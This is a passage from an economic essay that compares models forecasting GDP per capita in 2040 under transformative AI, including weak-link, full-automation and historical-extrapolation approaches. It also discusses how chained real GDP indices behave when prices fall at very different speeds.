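| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

The modest scenario reaches Acemoglu's ten-year gain by 2030, with AI adding less than half a percentage point to growth by then. GDP rises by more than TFP because automation makes investment more profitable, so firms add capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15% a year by 2030, labour's share of income has fallen from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers (managers, professionals, and sales and office staff) is unemployed. Wages in those jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, and wages in all other jobs are 34% higher.

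Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but they asked 10,980 US adults when AI will manage each of eight cognitive tasks, how widely people will use it, how much it will save, whether it will replace workers or help them, and how long a displaced worker will need to find a job. Given the median answers, the model predicts that AI will raise GDP by 8% by 2030 and lower cognitive employment by 4%, close to the substantial scenario. The survey is not independent support for the 8%, because respondents did not forecast GDP themselves. The figure is what their expectations about AI imply if the model is right.

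The model stops at 2030, mainly because it leaves out robots. The 15% growth also can't simply be extended, because it comes from AI spreading through cognitive work, which accounts for 62% of labour, and this growth runs out once AI has spread everywhere. If growth fell back to 2% straight after 2030, GDP per capita in 2040 would be 1.7 times its 2025 level in the extreme scenario. If something else, presumably robots, kept growth at 15% for another decade, it would be 5.6 times.

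### Weak links

Hulten's theorem breaks down for large changes because tasks depend on one another. A hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs nurses. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. For two tasks of equal importance, with outputs Y₁ and Y₂, total output is

Y = [½·Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·Y₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

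When σ is below one, a shortage of any one task limits total output. With σ = 0.5, one unit of each task gives one unit of output. If machines multiply the first task's output by ten, total output rises to 1.82. A hundredfold increase gives 1.98, and an infinite one gives 2. With σ = 0.2, even infinite output of the first task raises the total by only 19%. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Charles Jones of Stanford, who co-wrote the Anthropic scenarios, gets the same figure for an AI that replaces all cognitive labour, counted as half of the economy's inputs.

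Spending moves towards whatever stays scarce. In the example with σ = 0.5, the first task starts with half of all spending. After its output grows a hundredfold, its price has fallen so far that it receives 1%, and the task people still do receives 99%. The economist William Baumol described this effect, known as cost disease. Sectors with fast productivity growth shrink as a share of the economy, so the slow ones increasingly determine how fast the whole economy can grow.

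Computing is the best historical evidence that rapid progress in one technology need not speed up economic growth. A chart in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) puts information technology at roughly 3% to 4.5% of US output since 1985, although a pocket device now holds about 100 million times as many transistors as a machine of the early 1970s. Growth stayed near 2% throughout.

The 19% gain from automating cognitive work is close to the result in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), where cognitive labour is a third of GDP, σ is 0.3, and the gain is just under a fifth. The gain could be larger, though, because the calculation holds everything else fixed, so the former office workers contribute nothing elsewhere. If they instead move to the remaining human jobs and do them as well as the people already there, the same production function gives a gain of 48%.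 If investors also add capital until its return is back to normal, output ends up 2.7 times as high. That requires 2.7 times as much capital, which takes years to build, and it treats the AI as free. Even so, weak links limit the gain much less once workers and capital can move.

Jones and Tonetti present the fixed version as an introduction to their full model, in which workers can move. They calibrated the full model to US history since 1950 and estimate that machines improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Most of the benefit came from automating more tasks. If the set of automated tasks had not changed after 1950, TFP growth since then would have been at least 87% lower.

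A May 2026 update by Jones gives the model's latest projections for two cases. If automation continues at its historical pace, income per person in 2040 is 4% above trend. If machines in every industry improve as fast as computers have, a case Jones calls "Moore's Law everywhere", annual growth reaches 13% by 2040 and income per person is 3.2 times its trend level.

The fast path, however, begins in 2020 and has growth near 6% by 2025, about three times the actual rate. The multiple by 2040 is 2.8 if the path restarts in 2025 from its initial growth rate, and 3.7 if the economy instead joins the path's later, faster stretch.

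The measurements behind the model are also uncertain. No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each sector and estimate when each became automated. They call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation since 1950 was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the 3.6-point advantage of machines over people shrinks to 0.1 points.

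Some jobs, such as running a kindergarten, may always need humans. In the slow version of the model, whether they do makes no visible difference to output for the next 75 years. It matters a great deal after that, because growth explodes only if the last jobs that need humans are automated.

### Machines that build machines

Weak links of the human kind disappear if machines can do everything, including making more machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, begin with the simplest case:

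Y = AK + BL

Here K is the stock of machines, L the number of workers, and A and B what one of each produces in a year. Measured in machines, A is how many new machines one machine can build in a year. If people reinvest a share s of output and a share d of the machines wears out, the stock of machines eventually grows at a rate of about

sA − d.

In today's economy, adding machines without adding workers raises output by less and less, but here each new machine adds as much as the one before, so growth continues even without technological progress. Human labour soon contributes a negligible share of output, and total output grows at the same rate as the stock of machines.

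How fast that is depends on A. The table assumes that 5% of machines wear out each year.

| Time a machine needs to produce its own cost | A | Growth, 20% reinvested | Growth, 50% reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.5 | 5% | 20% |
| 1 year | 1 | 15% | 45% |
| 6 months | 2 | 35% | 95% |

If robots reinvest 20% of their output, explosive growth of 30% a year requires machines that produce output worth their own cost in seven months. Ordinary capital is far less productive. In the calibration that Korinek and colleagues use, it earns 11.5% of its cost a year before depreciation. If robots did no better, reinvesting 20% of their output would not replace the ones that wear out.

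A robot might achieve that. A $100,000 robot that did $50,000 worth of work a year would have an A of 0.5. If it worked around the clock and replaced three workers who each did that much, A would be 1.5 and growth would be 25%. But if robots wore out at 20% a year, which seems plausible for early models, growth would be only 10%. These figures assume that the value of a robot's work doesn't fall relative to its price as robots become common.

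If A rises, growth accelerates without limit in this simple model. Trammell and Korinek then add a fixed factor they call land. If land receives 5% of income, growth settles at the rate of technological progress divided by 0.05, so technological progress of 1% a year produces growth of 20% a year. With today's capital share of about a third, the same progress produces growth of 1.5%.

Growth approaches 20% only in the long run, so that figure is of little use for forecasting 2040. If the model starts from today's ratio of capital to output and 20% of output is reinvested, growth begins at about 3% and takes around ninety years to reach 10%. Full automation would transform the economy by 2040 only if robots were much more productive for their price than today's capital, or if their owners reinvested much more of the income from them.

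### Automated research

Better ideas can raise A, and AI can also help find them. Growth models usually assume that ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that US research productivity halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double every 13 years to keep GDP per person growing at a constant rate.

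Korinek and colleagues include automated research in their model and find that it has little effect by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. The effect is small because the model gives research a fixed share of GDP, so research input rises only as much as GDP does, by about a third. Korinek and colleagues describe the effect as a likely lower bound, because the model also leaves out ideas that lead to more automation.

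If AI instead multiplied effective research input by a hundred, the stock of ideas in the same equation would grow by 85% in the first year and almost fourfold within ten years, even with diminishing returns slowing its growth. The disagreement is about whether millions of AI researchers would amount to a hundredfold increase in input, or whether the need for laboratories, clinical trials and prototypes would keep the increase close to that of physical output. In Trammell and Korinek's review, automating production alone transforms growth, but automating research alone may not.

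In Jones and Tonetti's model, ideas speed up automation and automation speeds up ideas. They summarise the strength of this loop in a single number. If it is above one, each round of growth sets off a larger one and output eventually becomes infinite. Their slow case has a value of 0.95, which implies long-run growth of 19% a year, but the economy approaches that rate so gradually that growth is still about 3% at the end of the century. Their fast case has a value of 2.06, and even then income does not become infinite until around 2060.

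Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model contains nothing specific to AI. It treats all ideas as a single stock that improves every task, whereas companies would aim their research at whichever task was holding them back. It also has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment in chips and directly relieve the shortage of human labour. Adding targeted research and digital workers would raise growth, but Coey does not build a model that includes them, so the size of the effect is unknown.

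### Extrapolating long-run history

For most of history, each doubling of the world economy took less time than the last, and a curve fitted to that pattern reaches infinity on a definite date. For Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted such a curve, with random shocks added, to 12,000 years of world output. The median date at which it reached infinity was 2047.

In Roodman's fit, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half. On a smooth path that reaches infinite output in 2047, the world economy would grow by 26% in 2040 and be about eight times as large as in 2025, or about seven times as large per person. But the same path has growth of 8% in 2025, when the world economy grew by about 3%. If growth instead starts from the actual rate and accelerates by the same rule, it reaches only 4% in 2040, output per person is 1.5 times its 2025 level, and output becomes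 infinite in the 2080s. The higher 2040 figures therefore depend on the economy first catching up with a trend it has already fallen below.

Such curves have failed before. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and projected that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Roodman notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved. He takes this as a reason for humility, but also asks what to make of models that fit the past well but project an impossible future.

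Tom Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth proposes a mechanism for the past acceleration in growth. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because an economy can turn output into digital workers as fast as it can build chips and robots. This is a better argument than the curve alone because it explains both why growth accelerated and why the acceleration stopped. But it gives no particular reason to expect the acceleration to resume by 2040, and Davidson's question was about 2100.

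### Epoch AI's path and two charts

Epoch AI researchers Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman discussed the years to 2040 in a 2025 podcast. In the scenario they consider most likely, US growth doubles from 2% to about 4% by 2030, as AI companies earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year and spending on data centres soars. Around 2035, AI can do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person, and growth reaches 10%. They don't expect cognitive automation to push growth to 30%, because people in the US spend only about 30% of their working time on tasks they could do remotely. Reaching 30% growth would take robots, and there might be hundreds of millions or more of them by 2038. Edelman says "my forecasting fails" by 2040.

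If annual growth rises steadily to 10% in 2035 and stays there, US GDP per capita in 2040 is 2.6 times its 2025 level. If growth keeps climbing to 30% in 2040, the multiple is 4.3. One of the two forecasters gives a median date later than the date in their most likely scenario, possibly by a decade. This can happen because slower scenarios can be more likely in total even if each is less likely than the main one. A ten-year delay would cut the 2040 multiple to about 1.4, close to the ordinary trend.

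AI's cognitive abilities have advanced at least as fast as they expected. They said they would not be very surprised if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, within five years. The proof came in November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). This is weak evidence about robots, on which the second half of their path depends. One of their comparisons about robots is too pessimistic, because they suggest that the world makes about 100,000 cars a year, when the real number is in the tens of millions. If factories could build robots on the scale of cars, a hundred million would take a year or two.

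The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas's *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (2025) charts a similar range of futures for US GDP per capita to 2050. One line continues the historical trend and another runs slightly above it. In a "benign singularity" the line shoots upwards, and in a scenario of human extinction it drops to zero. The Dallas Fed's economists put little weight on either extreme. The chart is useful for showing how far opinions differ, but no model produces the two extreme lines, so it offers no separate estimate for 2040.

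O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, did the same for world GDP per capita. They took five published accounts, from an intelligence explosion to human extinction, and applied the average growth rate that each implies from 2025 to 2050. Because an average rate spreads growth evenly, this method can greatly overstate GDP per capita in 2040 for an account in which little happens until 2035. They think the results differ mainly because AI researchers expect AI with general human abilities, while most economists model systems like those of 2023. That explanation fits Acemoglu but not Jones, who considers machines that can do every task and still finds slow growth. If humans went extinct, GDP per capita would be undefined rather than zero, because both output and population would be zero.

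### Whether the last bottlenecks are human

The best reply to the weak-links models is that they assume people are the weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts Jones and Tonetti's framework but expects robots to match typical human workers at general physical labour around the end of this decade. After that, a low elasticity of substitution matters much less, because owners can build more of whatever is scarce. People might still provide some services, such as dementia care, but these would not limit the production of robots and power stations. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 and attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones to when robots become good enough.

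A low elasticity delays growth as well as limiting it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) compares economies that all become a hundred times richer after full automation. The gain arrives later when tasks depend more on one another, because bottlenecks remain until the final tasks are automated. We should therefore expect decades of stable 2% growth whether or not an explosion follows, so we can't use the history of computing to determine which will happen.

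Economists make the strong counterargument that automating the last tasks has repeatedly taken much longer than the first demonstrations suggested. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after the US defence agency DARPA's 2005 race for driverless vehicles, and that radiologists are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Reading scans was only one of their tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves consider slow automation one of the more compelling objections to explosive growth, but they think it is unlikely to prevent such growth.

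A delay of five or ten years is enough to keep GDP per capita low in 2040. Even if robots arrived by 2030, owners would still have to build vast numbers of them, along with the mines, factories and power stations they need. Optimists can answer that the returns would be enormous and that governments and companies have expanded production very fast when the stakes were high, as the United States did with aircraft in the Second World War.

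The historical pace of automation now looks like a poor guide to how quickly cognitive work will be automated. AI systems can learn many tasks at once, while the machines in Jones and Tonetti's data took over tasks one at a time. The growth forecast in Jones and Tonetti's slow case therefore seems too low if transformative AI is near. How quickly physical work will be automated is much less certain, and most of the growth beyond a doubling or tripling of income depends on it.

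### The models side by side

The table converts each model's result into a multiple of 2025 GDP per capita. Where a source gives only a gain over trend, the calculation uses a trend of 2% annual growth per person. Assumed population growth is 0.3% a year for the United States and 0.7% for the world. In the two full-automation rows, growth is ordinary through 2035, and owners then reinvest 20% of output.

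| Model and case | Assumption that drives the result | Multiple by 2040 | GDP per capita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Share of tasks: under 5% in ten years | 1.4 | $93,000 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | Share of tasks: AI used for 4% of work by 2030 | 1.3–1.4 | $89,000–93,000 |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow | Substitutability: low, with automation at its historical pace | 1.4 | $95,000 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme, then 2% growth | Share of tasks: 30% of work by 2030, with no further gains | 1.7 | $115,000 |
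| Full automation, machines produce their cost in a year | Speed of investment: machines grow by 15% a year | 2.4 | $164,000 |
| Epoch AI, growth stays at 10% | Share of tasks: all cognitive work by 2035, few robots | 2.6 | $177,000 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast | Share of tasks: all machines improve as fast as computers | 2.8–3.7 | $187,000–253,000 |
| Epoch AI, growth climbs to 30% | Speed of investment: hundreds of millions of robots by 2038 | 4.3 | $295,000 |
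| Full automation, machines produce their cost in six months | Speed of investment: machines grow by 35% a year | 5.4 | $366,000 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme, then 15% growth | Share of tasks: physical work follows cognitive work | 5.6 | $383,000 |
| Roodman's curve, actual 2025 growth rate | Acceleration as in the past, from today's pace | 1.5 | $19,000 (world) |
| Roodman's curve, ending in 2047 | Acceleration as in the past, after catching up with the trend | 7.2 | $87,000 (world) |

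Several of the rows share an author. Jones co-wrote the Anthropic scenarios and the weak-links model, and Korinek co-wrote the Anthropic scenarios and the review of full automation. Their agreement on how the mechanisms work is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers would be. Work by these two economists still gives multiples from 1.3 to well above 5, which shows how much the results depend on the inputs.

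The models also cast doubt on the economists' survey forecasts. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist's growth rates imply GDP per capita of about $107,000 in 2040. The extreme Anthropic scenario reaches $115,000 even if AI adds nothing to growth after 2030. That scenario assumes AI performs less than half of today's cognitive work, whereas in the survey's rapid scenario AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An economist who accepts the rapid scenario and still forecasts $107,000 must think businesses will adopt the technology much more slowly, or save much less by using it, than Korinek and colleagues assume.

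## How real GDP behaves when prices fall at very different speeds

Growth models treat output as a single quantity, but statisticians have to calculate it from thousands of goods. Transformative AI would probably make some of those goods thousands of times cheaper while others stayed about as scarce as they are now. Two standard ways of calculating real GDP can then differ by a factor of more than twenty.

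### Old prices, new prices and the chain

Suppose an economy produces only computing and haircuts. In year 1 it sells 100 units of each at $1 each. In year 2 computing costs one cent a unit and people buy 10,000 units, while haircuts still cost $1 and people buy 110.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending at each year's own prices | $200 | $210 | 1.05 times |
| Output at year-1 prices | $200 | $10,110 | 51 times |
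| Output at year-2 prices | $101 | $210 | 2.1 times |

Each extra unit of computing counts for a dollar at year-1 prices but only a cent at year-2 prices. Year-2 prices also value the computing of year 1 at a cent per unit, so haircuts make up almost all of the starting total. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two growth factors, √(50.6 × 2.08) ≈ 10.3.

A chain-weighted index multiplies the yearly Fisher figures together. Suppose year 3 repeats the pattern, with the price of computing falling to a hundredth of a cent per unit and people buying a million units and 121 haircuts. Output in year 3 is then 5,001 times its year-1 level at year-1 prices, but only 2.2 times at year-3 prices. On the chained index, it is 10.3 × 9.8, or about 100 times, its year-1 level.

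Over short periods, chaining comes down to a simple rule. Growth in real output is the average growth of the quantities, weighted by each good's share of spending:

g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + …

Here σ is a good's share of spending and g with a subscript is the growth rate of its quantity. A good that makes up 20% of spending and grows by 5% adds one percentage point to real GDP growth.

Computing contributes so much in the example because people keep spending about half their money on it as its price falls. If they had bought only 1,000 units in year 2, computing would have fallen to 8% of spending, and the Fisher index would have grown by a factor of 2.6 instead of 10.3. If they again bought ten times as much after the next hundredfold price cut, the index would grow by a factor of only 1.4 in year 3. Output growth would soon slow to about 10% a year, the growth rate of haircuts, however fast computing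 improved.

The United States switched to a chained Fisher index in 1996, as Whelan (2000) explains in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*. The older method valued every year's output at the prices of one base year. BEA, which compiles US GDP, calls the choice of base period one of the most basic problems in measuring real output. The San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (2002) gives the example of an economy where computer output grows 10% a year and orange output doesn't grow at all. If spending on the two is equal at the start, growth at first-year prices rises from 5% to 8.7% after twenty years, although neither industry has sped up. Similarly, US growth measured at 1992 prices reached 6.6% by 1998, well above the chain-weighted rate, according to the San Francisco Fed.

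Most advanced countries now chain their national accounts, as Oulton (2025) notes in *To chain or not to chain?*. The Fisher index is only one of infinitely many formulas in its class, so choosing it is somewhat arbitrary, but the choice matters little when prices change by a few per cent a year.

### Goods that nobody revolutionised

US real GDP has grown about sixfold since 1960. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, says he thinks this is far too low. He guesses that an equivalent of his laptop, noise-cancelling earbuds, smartphone or internet connection would have cost at least a hundred times the average annual income in 1960, if anyone could have made it at all.

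Wentworth attributes this to statisticians valuing output at recent prices. The price of a transistor has fallen by a factor of perhaps a trillion, so at today's prices all the transistors of 1960 were worth almost nothing. Real estate has a large weight because it is still expensive. He concludes that over long periods, real GDP mostly tracks the goods whose production has not been revolutionised.

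If that is right, the smoothness of past GDP growth is no evidence that AI progress will be smooth. Even after an enormous jump in AI, something would still be expensive, perhaps only old master paintings, and it would dominate real GDP calculated at the new prices. Wentworth also thinks the argument explains why growth has slowed over the past two decades. Nearly every industry used to improve quickly. Builders, for example, gained plywood, standard lumber sizes and indoor plumbing. More recently, rapid progress has mostly been in information technology.

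The argument works for end-year prices, which give 2.1 in the haircut economy, but it is too strong for a chained index. Wentworth mentions that the US uses a chained index and thinks the long-run lesson is much the same, but computing accounts for about 98% of chained growth in the haircut economy. Chaining weights each improvement by the good's share of spending when the improvement happened, so a revolutionised good stops counting only once people spend little on it. Information technology has kept a small but steady share of US output. At 4% of spending, quality-adjusted growth of 25% a year would add one percentage point to GDP growth. That is a large part of total growth, so the GDP figures do include the electronics revolution, although its weight is small.

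Using old prices throughout would give the revolution a much larger weight. Wentworth defends this as a way to indicate how strange today would look to someone from 1960, but not as a measure of how much better life has become. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, rejects base-year weights as a replacement for chaining. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, he writes, the result would be a weird world of free orange juice, not an economy that had meaningfully exploded. Yet at $2 a litre, that juice would be worth more than 20 million years of current world output. Old prices mislead here because they are what people paid when a good was scarce. A rich buyer in 1960 might have paid a fortune for the first smartphone, but nobody would have paid that much for the billionth.

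### When the index measures something

A chained index avoids both extremes, but it isn't obvious what "100 times" means when one quantity has grown ten thousandfold and the other by a fifth. Trammell explains that the figure has a clear meaning if everyone has the same preferences and divides their budget in the same proportions however rich they become (homothetic preferences).

For homothetic preferences, there is a way to score bundles of goods, U, such that doubling every quantity doubles the score. Suppose people take prices as given and spend their money as well as they can. Then the ratio of any two prices equals the ratio of the satisfaction that one more unit of each good brings. This makes it possible to replace prices with marginal utilities, Uᵢ, in a good's share of spending:

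σᵢ = pᵢxᵢ / Σpⱼxⱼ = Uᵢxᵢ / ΣUⱼxⱼ.

A theorem of Euler's states that, for a score of this kind, ΣUⱼxⱼ is simply U. The share-weighted growth rate is therefore

g = Σσᵢgᵢ = ΣUᵢxᵢgᵢ / U,

which is the growth rate of U itself. If real output rises tenfold, people are as well off as they would be with ten times as much of everything they had before. And because U depends only on what people consume now, it makes no difference how the economy got there.

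Nobody has such preferences, since people spend a smaller share of their money on food as they get richer. Preferences also differ from person to person, which would matter more if most of the gains from AI went to a few owners. The index weights goods by the dollars spent on them, so if the richest 1% did half of all the spending, their purchases would make up half of the index's weight.

Trammell distinguishes this problem from more familiar complaints about GDP, such as its omission of housework, free software and health. Statisticians could in principle find prices for those things and add them, but the result would still be an average of growth rates whose relation to well-being depends on how tastes change with income.

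These tastes change slowly enough that GDP works well for most purposes. People in countries with a high GDP can afford more of the goods available at the time, recessions reduce output of nearly everything, and GDP has risen over centuries as technology has improved. But these comparisons are all between places or dates in actual history. Trammell argues that we can learn little from them about how two possible futures with different technologies compare, and a forecast for 2040 under transformative AI is that kind of comparison.

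### Full automation that ends in 1.5% growth

One of Trammell's simplest examples shows how far the two can diverge. People in it have the utility function

u = ln x₁ + x₂.

The first unit of good 1 is worth a great deal and each later unit is worth less, while every unit of good 2 is worth the same. At first only good 1 exists, and its output grows 2% a year. When people have one unit each, a breakthrough automates all production and makes good 2 possible, initially at the same cost as good 1.

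For the next 14 years, productivity in both industries grows continuously at 30% a year. Prices stay equal, so people keep buying one unit of good 1, and all the extra capacity goes into good 2. By year 14, total output is e^(0.3×14) ≈ 67 units, of which 66 are good 2. Real GDP also grows at 30% a year over this period.

Then productivity in good 2 stops growing, while output of good 1 starts doubling every year. Each doubling halves the value of an additional unit, so people keep spending 1/67 of their budget on good 1. Real GDP therefore grows by 100% ÷ 67, or 1.5% a year, which is slower than before automation.

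If good 2 had never existed, real GDP would now be doubling every year, even though having good 2 makes everyone better off. The result would be more extreme if people could get only limited satisfaction from good 1. Real GDP growth would then fall towards zero even if output of good 1 accelerated without limit.

But the slowdown comes late. If the breakthrough happened at the end of 2026, growth would be slow from 2040 on, but GDP per capita in 2040 would already be 67 times its starting level. The example gives good reason to doubt that full automation must produce fast growth indefinitely, but it does little to support a low forecast for 2040. GDP per capita would be low in 2040 only if slow-growing new goods took over much of people's spending early in the transition.

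### String quartets and the order of events

In another of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and output grows 5% a year. Eventually someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows 1% a year once there are enough to matter. People can get only so much satisfaction from either food or music on a given day. As food becomes abundant, they spend a growing share of their money on music, and real GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%, even though they have as much food as they would have had without the quartet, and music as well.

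Now suppose the quartets disappear. Real GDP falls, and although people have exactly the food they would have had if nobody had invented quartets, real GDP is lower than it would have been. If half of all spending went to quartets for twenty years, real GDP would grow 3% a year and reach 1.8 times its starting level, compared with 2.7 times without quartets. After the quartets disappear, food output is 2.7 times its starting level on both paths, but measured GDP is at most 1.8 times its starting level on the path that had quartets.

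This is path dependence, meaning that the level of real GDP depends on how prices and quantities changed along the way, as well as where they ended up. It can also push real GDP upwards. Suppose output of a fashionable good doubles when the good accounts for 10% of spending, then halves when it accounts for only 1%. The doubling adds about 7% to real GDP and the halving removes less than 1%, so real GDP ends up about 6% higher even though every quantity is back where it began.

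Trammell extends the quartet example to a long list of inventions, with food growing at 5% a year, quartets at 2.5%, haircuts at 1.7% and so on. If people invent the first *n* goods, long-run GDP growth is 5/*n*%. Each further invention makes people better off but lowers GDP growth, so someone who chose among these futures by GDP growth would always choose the worst one.

Newer goods don't have to grow more slowly. Semiconductors improved much faster than musical performance, which is far older. Trammell gives two reasons why more variety could still slow growth: a fixed number of researchers must cover more products, and producers learn slowly when they make something in small numbers. The first is less convincing when AI does the research, because the number of researchers is then no longer fixed. The second applies to robots too, although they could run many more trials in a year than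 people can.

### A steady flow of new goods

New goods may also explain why measured growth has been so steady. Ryo Horii, an economist at the University of Osaka, notes that US output per person has grown at a nearly constant rate since the 1830s, and that most growth models reproduce this by assuming that the quantity, quality or variety of goods grows exponentially. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023) shows that measured growth can stay positive without exponential growth in any of the three, if companies keep introducing new goods, prices fall as goods age, and people spend only a limited share of their money on very old goods.

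Horii's simplest example is a series of medicines for different diseases, with one new medicine appearing each period. Each medicine costs 2 when new, 1 in the next period and nothing after that. People take one unit of it in the first period, two in the second and three from then on. At this period's prices, output is worth 4, from one unit of the newest medicine at 2 and two units of the previous one at 1. The previous period's output is worth only 1 at these prices, because the one unit of what was then the newest medicine now costs 1 and everything older is free. Measured growth is therefore 300%, and it stays at 300% every period because the same prices and quantities recur, shifted by one medicine. Yet the number of medicines rises by only one per period, and people never take more than three units of any of them.

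Horii's full model has an explicit formula for long-run growth:

g = β(ψ − ε)/(1 − ε).

Here β is how fast a brand-new good improves, ψ is how strongly past improvements help with further ones, and ε is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how much more people buy when the price falls. The formula applies when ψ is greater than ε. With Horii's illustrative values (β = 4%, ψ = 0.9 and ε = 0.8), growth is 2% a year.

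The formula separates two ways AI could speed up growth. If AI helps researchers invent more goods each year, growth rises at first but then returns to its old rate, because the larger flow of inventions eventually produces a proportionally larger stock of goods that people already buy. If AI instead makes each new good improve ten times as fast, β rises to 40% and growth to 20%.

Trammell has a related model in which every good eventually becomes free. Copies of the *Canterbury Tales* are already free, since anyone can open the text in any number of browser windows, and readers now spend their money on new books. In the model, good *n* becomes free at time *n*. Before that, a unit of spending buys 1/(n − t) units of it at time *t*. People can get at most one unit of satisfaction from each good, so they stop paying for old goods and buy only those within one period of becoming free. A good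 that is a fraction *i* of a period away has a spending share of −4*i* ln *i* and a growth rate of −1/(*i* ln *i*). Multiplying the two gives 4 for every good, so real GDP grows at a constant 400% per period, even though the output of each good accelerates to infinity.

The 400% is growth per period, so the annual rate depends on how long a period is. If goods take 200 years to go from first sales to being free, growth is 2% a year. If AI cut that to 20 years, growth would be 20% a year. Both models can therefore explain why growth stays steady while technology advances at a steady pace, but neither gives a reason for growth to stay at 2% if AI speeds up the whole process.

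The evidence that the real economy works like this is limited. Trammell cites research by James Bessen, which found that several important categories of goods took a growing share of GDP as they became more abundant, then a shrinking share as people had enough of them. Trammell suggests that this helps explain two centuries of steady growth, but he calls the idea a "tentative guess".

### Is this just cost disease?

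An economist could reply that this is ordinary cost disease, in which spending moves to whatever improves slowly. If good 2 in the two-good economy had always been available, but at a price nobody wanted to pay, the later slowdown would be the same. It comes from the utility function and from the assumption that productivity in good 2 stops growing, neither of which depends on automation. On this view, the example illustrates the effect of preferences more than the effect of AI, and a forecaster should study what people buy as they get richer.

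The reply is right about the mechanism, but cost disease usually depends on work that only people can do, so it would end if robots learned to do that work. Trammell's version would persist because his economy is already fully automated, and productivity in the slow good grows slowly even when robots make it. Such goods could appear at the same time as full automation for a common reason, since a technology that could produce everything people make today could probably also produce things they would otherwise never have made.

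Still, the argument holds only if there is a good that people want enough to spend most of their money on and that capable machines improve only slowly. A treatment for ageing might qualify, if testing each new version took decades. Most physical goods would not, since robots could build more factories for them. Past experience is a weak guide to how many such goods exist, because at 30% annual growth incomes rise almost fourteenfold in ten years, and there is little data on what a whole population would buy at that level.

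### Estimates of peak growth

Trammell still treats growth rates six or seven orders of magnitude above today's as a natural central case for a fully automated world. Such an economy can grow as fast as its robots can replicate. He uses octopuses, which can multiply by 250,000 in a year, as a lower bound on the fastest replication that is physically possible. If robots matched that rate and people saved a fifth of output, output would rise 50,000-fold in a year, doubling about every three weeks.

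The uncertainty around that case is enormous. His middle 50% range for peak growth under full automation runs from ten times today's rate to a trillion times. He also gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources, beaches or human company, permanently limits GDP before growth has risen tenfold. The lower end of the range leaves another quarter of the remaining two thirds below ten times today's rate, so the overall probability is

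1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.

His median estimate is therefore that growth will peak at about ten times today's rate. For the world economy, that is roughly 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth.

Trammell makes clear that these August 2026 estimates of the highest growth rate ever reached are personal judgements. He finds it entirely plausible that slow adoption and internationally coordinated regulation will hold growth back for two or three decades, so someone could accept all of his numbers and still forecast an ordinary GDP per capita for 2040.

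### A test on the US AI sector

Prices in the AI industry are already falling much faster than prices elsewhere. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that the US AI sector was worth about $250 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. They also estimate that, adjusted for quality, the sector grew by about 2,600% in each of 2024 and 2025.

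They treat AI as an island that trades with the human economy. It imports electricity and labour, exports the output of its models, and invests in training new ones. To estimate its size, they convert the electricity that data centres use into hours of work by each type of chip, and value those hours at rental prices. This gives $219 billion of computing in 2025, which they split evenly between training models and running them because they have little data on the true split. They assume that AI companies sell the output of their models for 1.5 times the cost of the computing. Subtracting electricity and labour leaves $250.7 billion, up from $102.5 billion in 2024.

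The 2,600% figure comes mostly from falling prices. At a fixed level of performance on benchmark tests, the price of a unit of text from a model falls by about 97% a year. Answers also get 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of a comparable answer falls by about 94%, to about a sixteenth of its previous level. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by about two thirds a year. Korinek and McKelvey put the sector's 2025 output at $31.2 trillion in 2023 dollars, about as much as all of US GDP.

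The sector made up only 0.35% of US GDP in 2024 and grew by 2,658% in 2025, so at 2024 prices it contributed 9 percentage points to GDP growth. At 2025 prices it contributed less than one point, and the Fisher index puts the contribution at about 5. The whole economy grew by roughly 2% that year. Multiplying the sector's growth by its 2025 share of GDP, about 0.8%, gives 22 points, which is too high because growth measured from 2024 should be multiplied by the 2024 share.

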